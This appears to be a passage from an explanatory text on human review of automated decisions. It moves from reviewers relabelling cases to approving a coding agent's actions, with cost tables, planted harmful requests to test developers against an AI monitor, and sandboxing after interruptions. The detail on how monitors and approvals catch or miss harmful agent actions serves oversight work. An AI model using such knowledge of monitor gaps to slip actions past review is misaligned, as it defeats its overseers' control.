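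People may also relabel cases to suit themselves. A reviewer with a long queue could mark mild applications as severe so that the machine takes them. If reviewers did this to 500 of the 2,500 mild applications, the machine would make 80 errors on them where the reviewers would have made 30. The office would save $30,000 in reviews but lose $50,000 to the extra errors. This loss would not show in the office's figures, because the machine's error rate on applications labelled "severe" would fall from 24% to 22.7%. To detect relabelling, a second person should label a random sample without knowing the original labels. A sudden change in the share of cases in each stratum just after the rule takes effect is another sign.

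### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use coding agents, which write and run software in many steps, are now in this position all day. Depending on its settings, an agent may ask permission before changing a file, installing a program or deleting data. The person can approve or refuse each request, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

The AI company Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, rather than stopped paying attention. However, experienced users may also give the agent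 different tasks, and these rates don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

A company can apply the office's procedure by grouping actions by what they could damage and whether anyone could undo them. In this invented example, its developers, whose time costs $100 an hour, receive 20,000 approval requests a month. They spend 10 seconds reviewing each reversible action and 30 seconds reviewing each irreversible one.

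| | Reversible actions | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests | 18 | 20 |
| Harmful requests that developers refuse | 6 | 10 |
| Average harm from each | $200 | $5,000 |
| Harm prevented | $1,200 | $50,000 |
| Cost of developers' time | $1,700 short of $6,700, or $5,000 | $1,700 |

The developers' time costs $6,700 a month, of which $5,000 is spent reviewing reversible actions and prevents only $1,200 of harm. The company should let the agent take those actions without asking and keep human approval for the irreversible ones. This would also cut the requests from 20,000 to 2,000, which may help developers stay alert.

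Accuracy is not a useful measure here because only 38 of the 20,000 requests are harmful, so a developer who approved everything would be right 99.8% of the time. A random audit wouldn't help much either, because a 2% sample of the irreversible requests would contain only 40, with about a one-in-three chance that at least one is harmful.

The company could learn more by planting 50 harmful requests, blocking any that a developer approves from running, and recording whether a second AI program that monitors the agent would have stopped each one. Suppose the developers catch 25 and the monitor catches 40, including 22 that the developers also caught. Together they catch 43, three more than the monitor alone.

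If real requests follow the same pattern, developers prevent about 1.2 harmful irreversible actions a month that the monitor would miss. Preventing them is worth $6,000, and the developers' time costs $1,700. But this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on three out of 50 planted requests, and the true value could be as low as about $1,250. The company would need to test more planted requests to be confident that human approval pays for itself, and to repeat the test whenever the agent or the monitor changed.

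Refusals and interruptions create a selective labels problem, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next. The company can often solve this by letting a copy of the agent continue in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can't affect real systems. The log should also record the state of the work after an interruption. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage than letting it finish, so Article 14's requirement of a safe stop would be sensible for these agents even where the Act doesn't apply.
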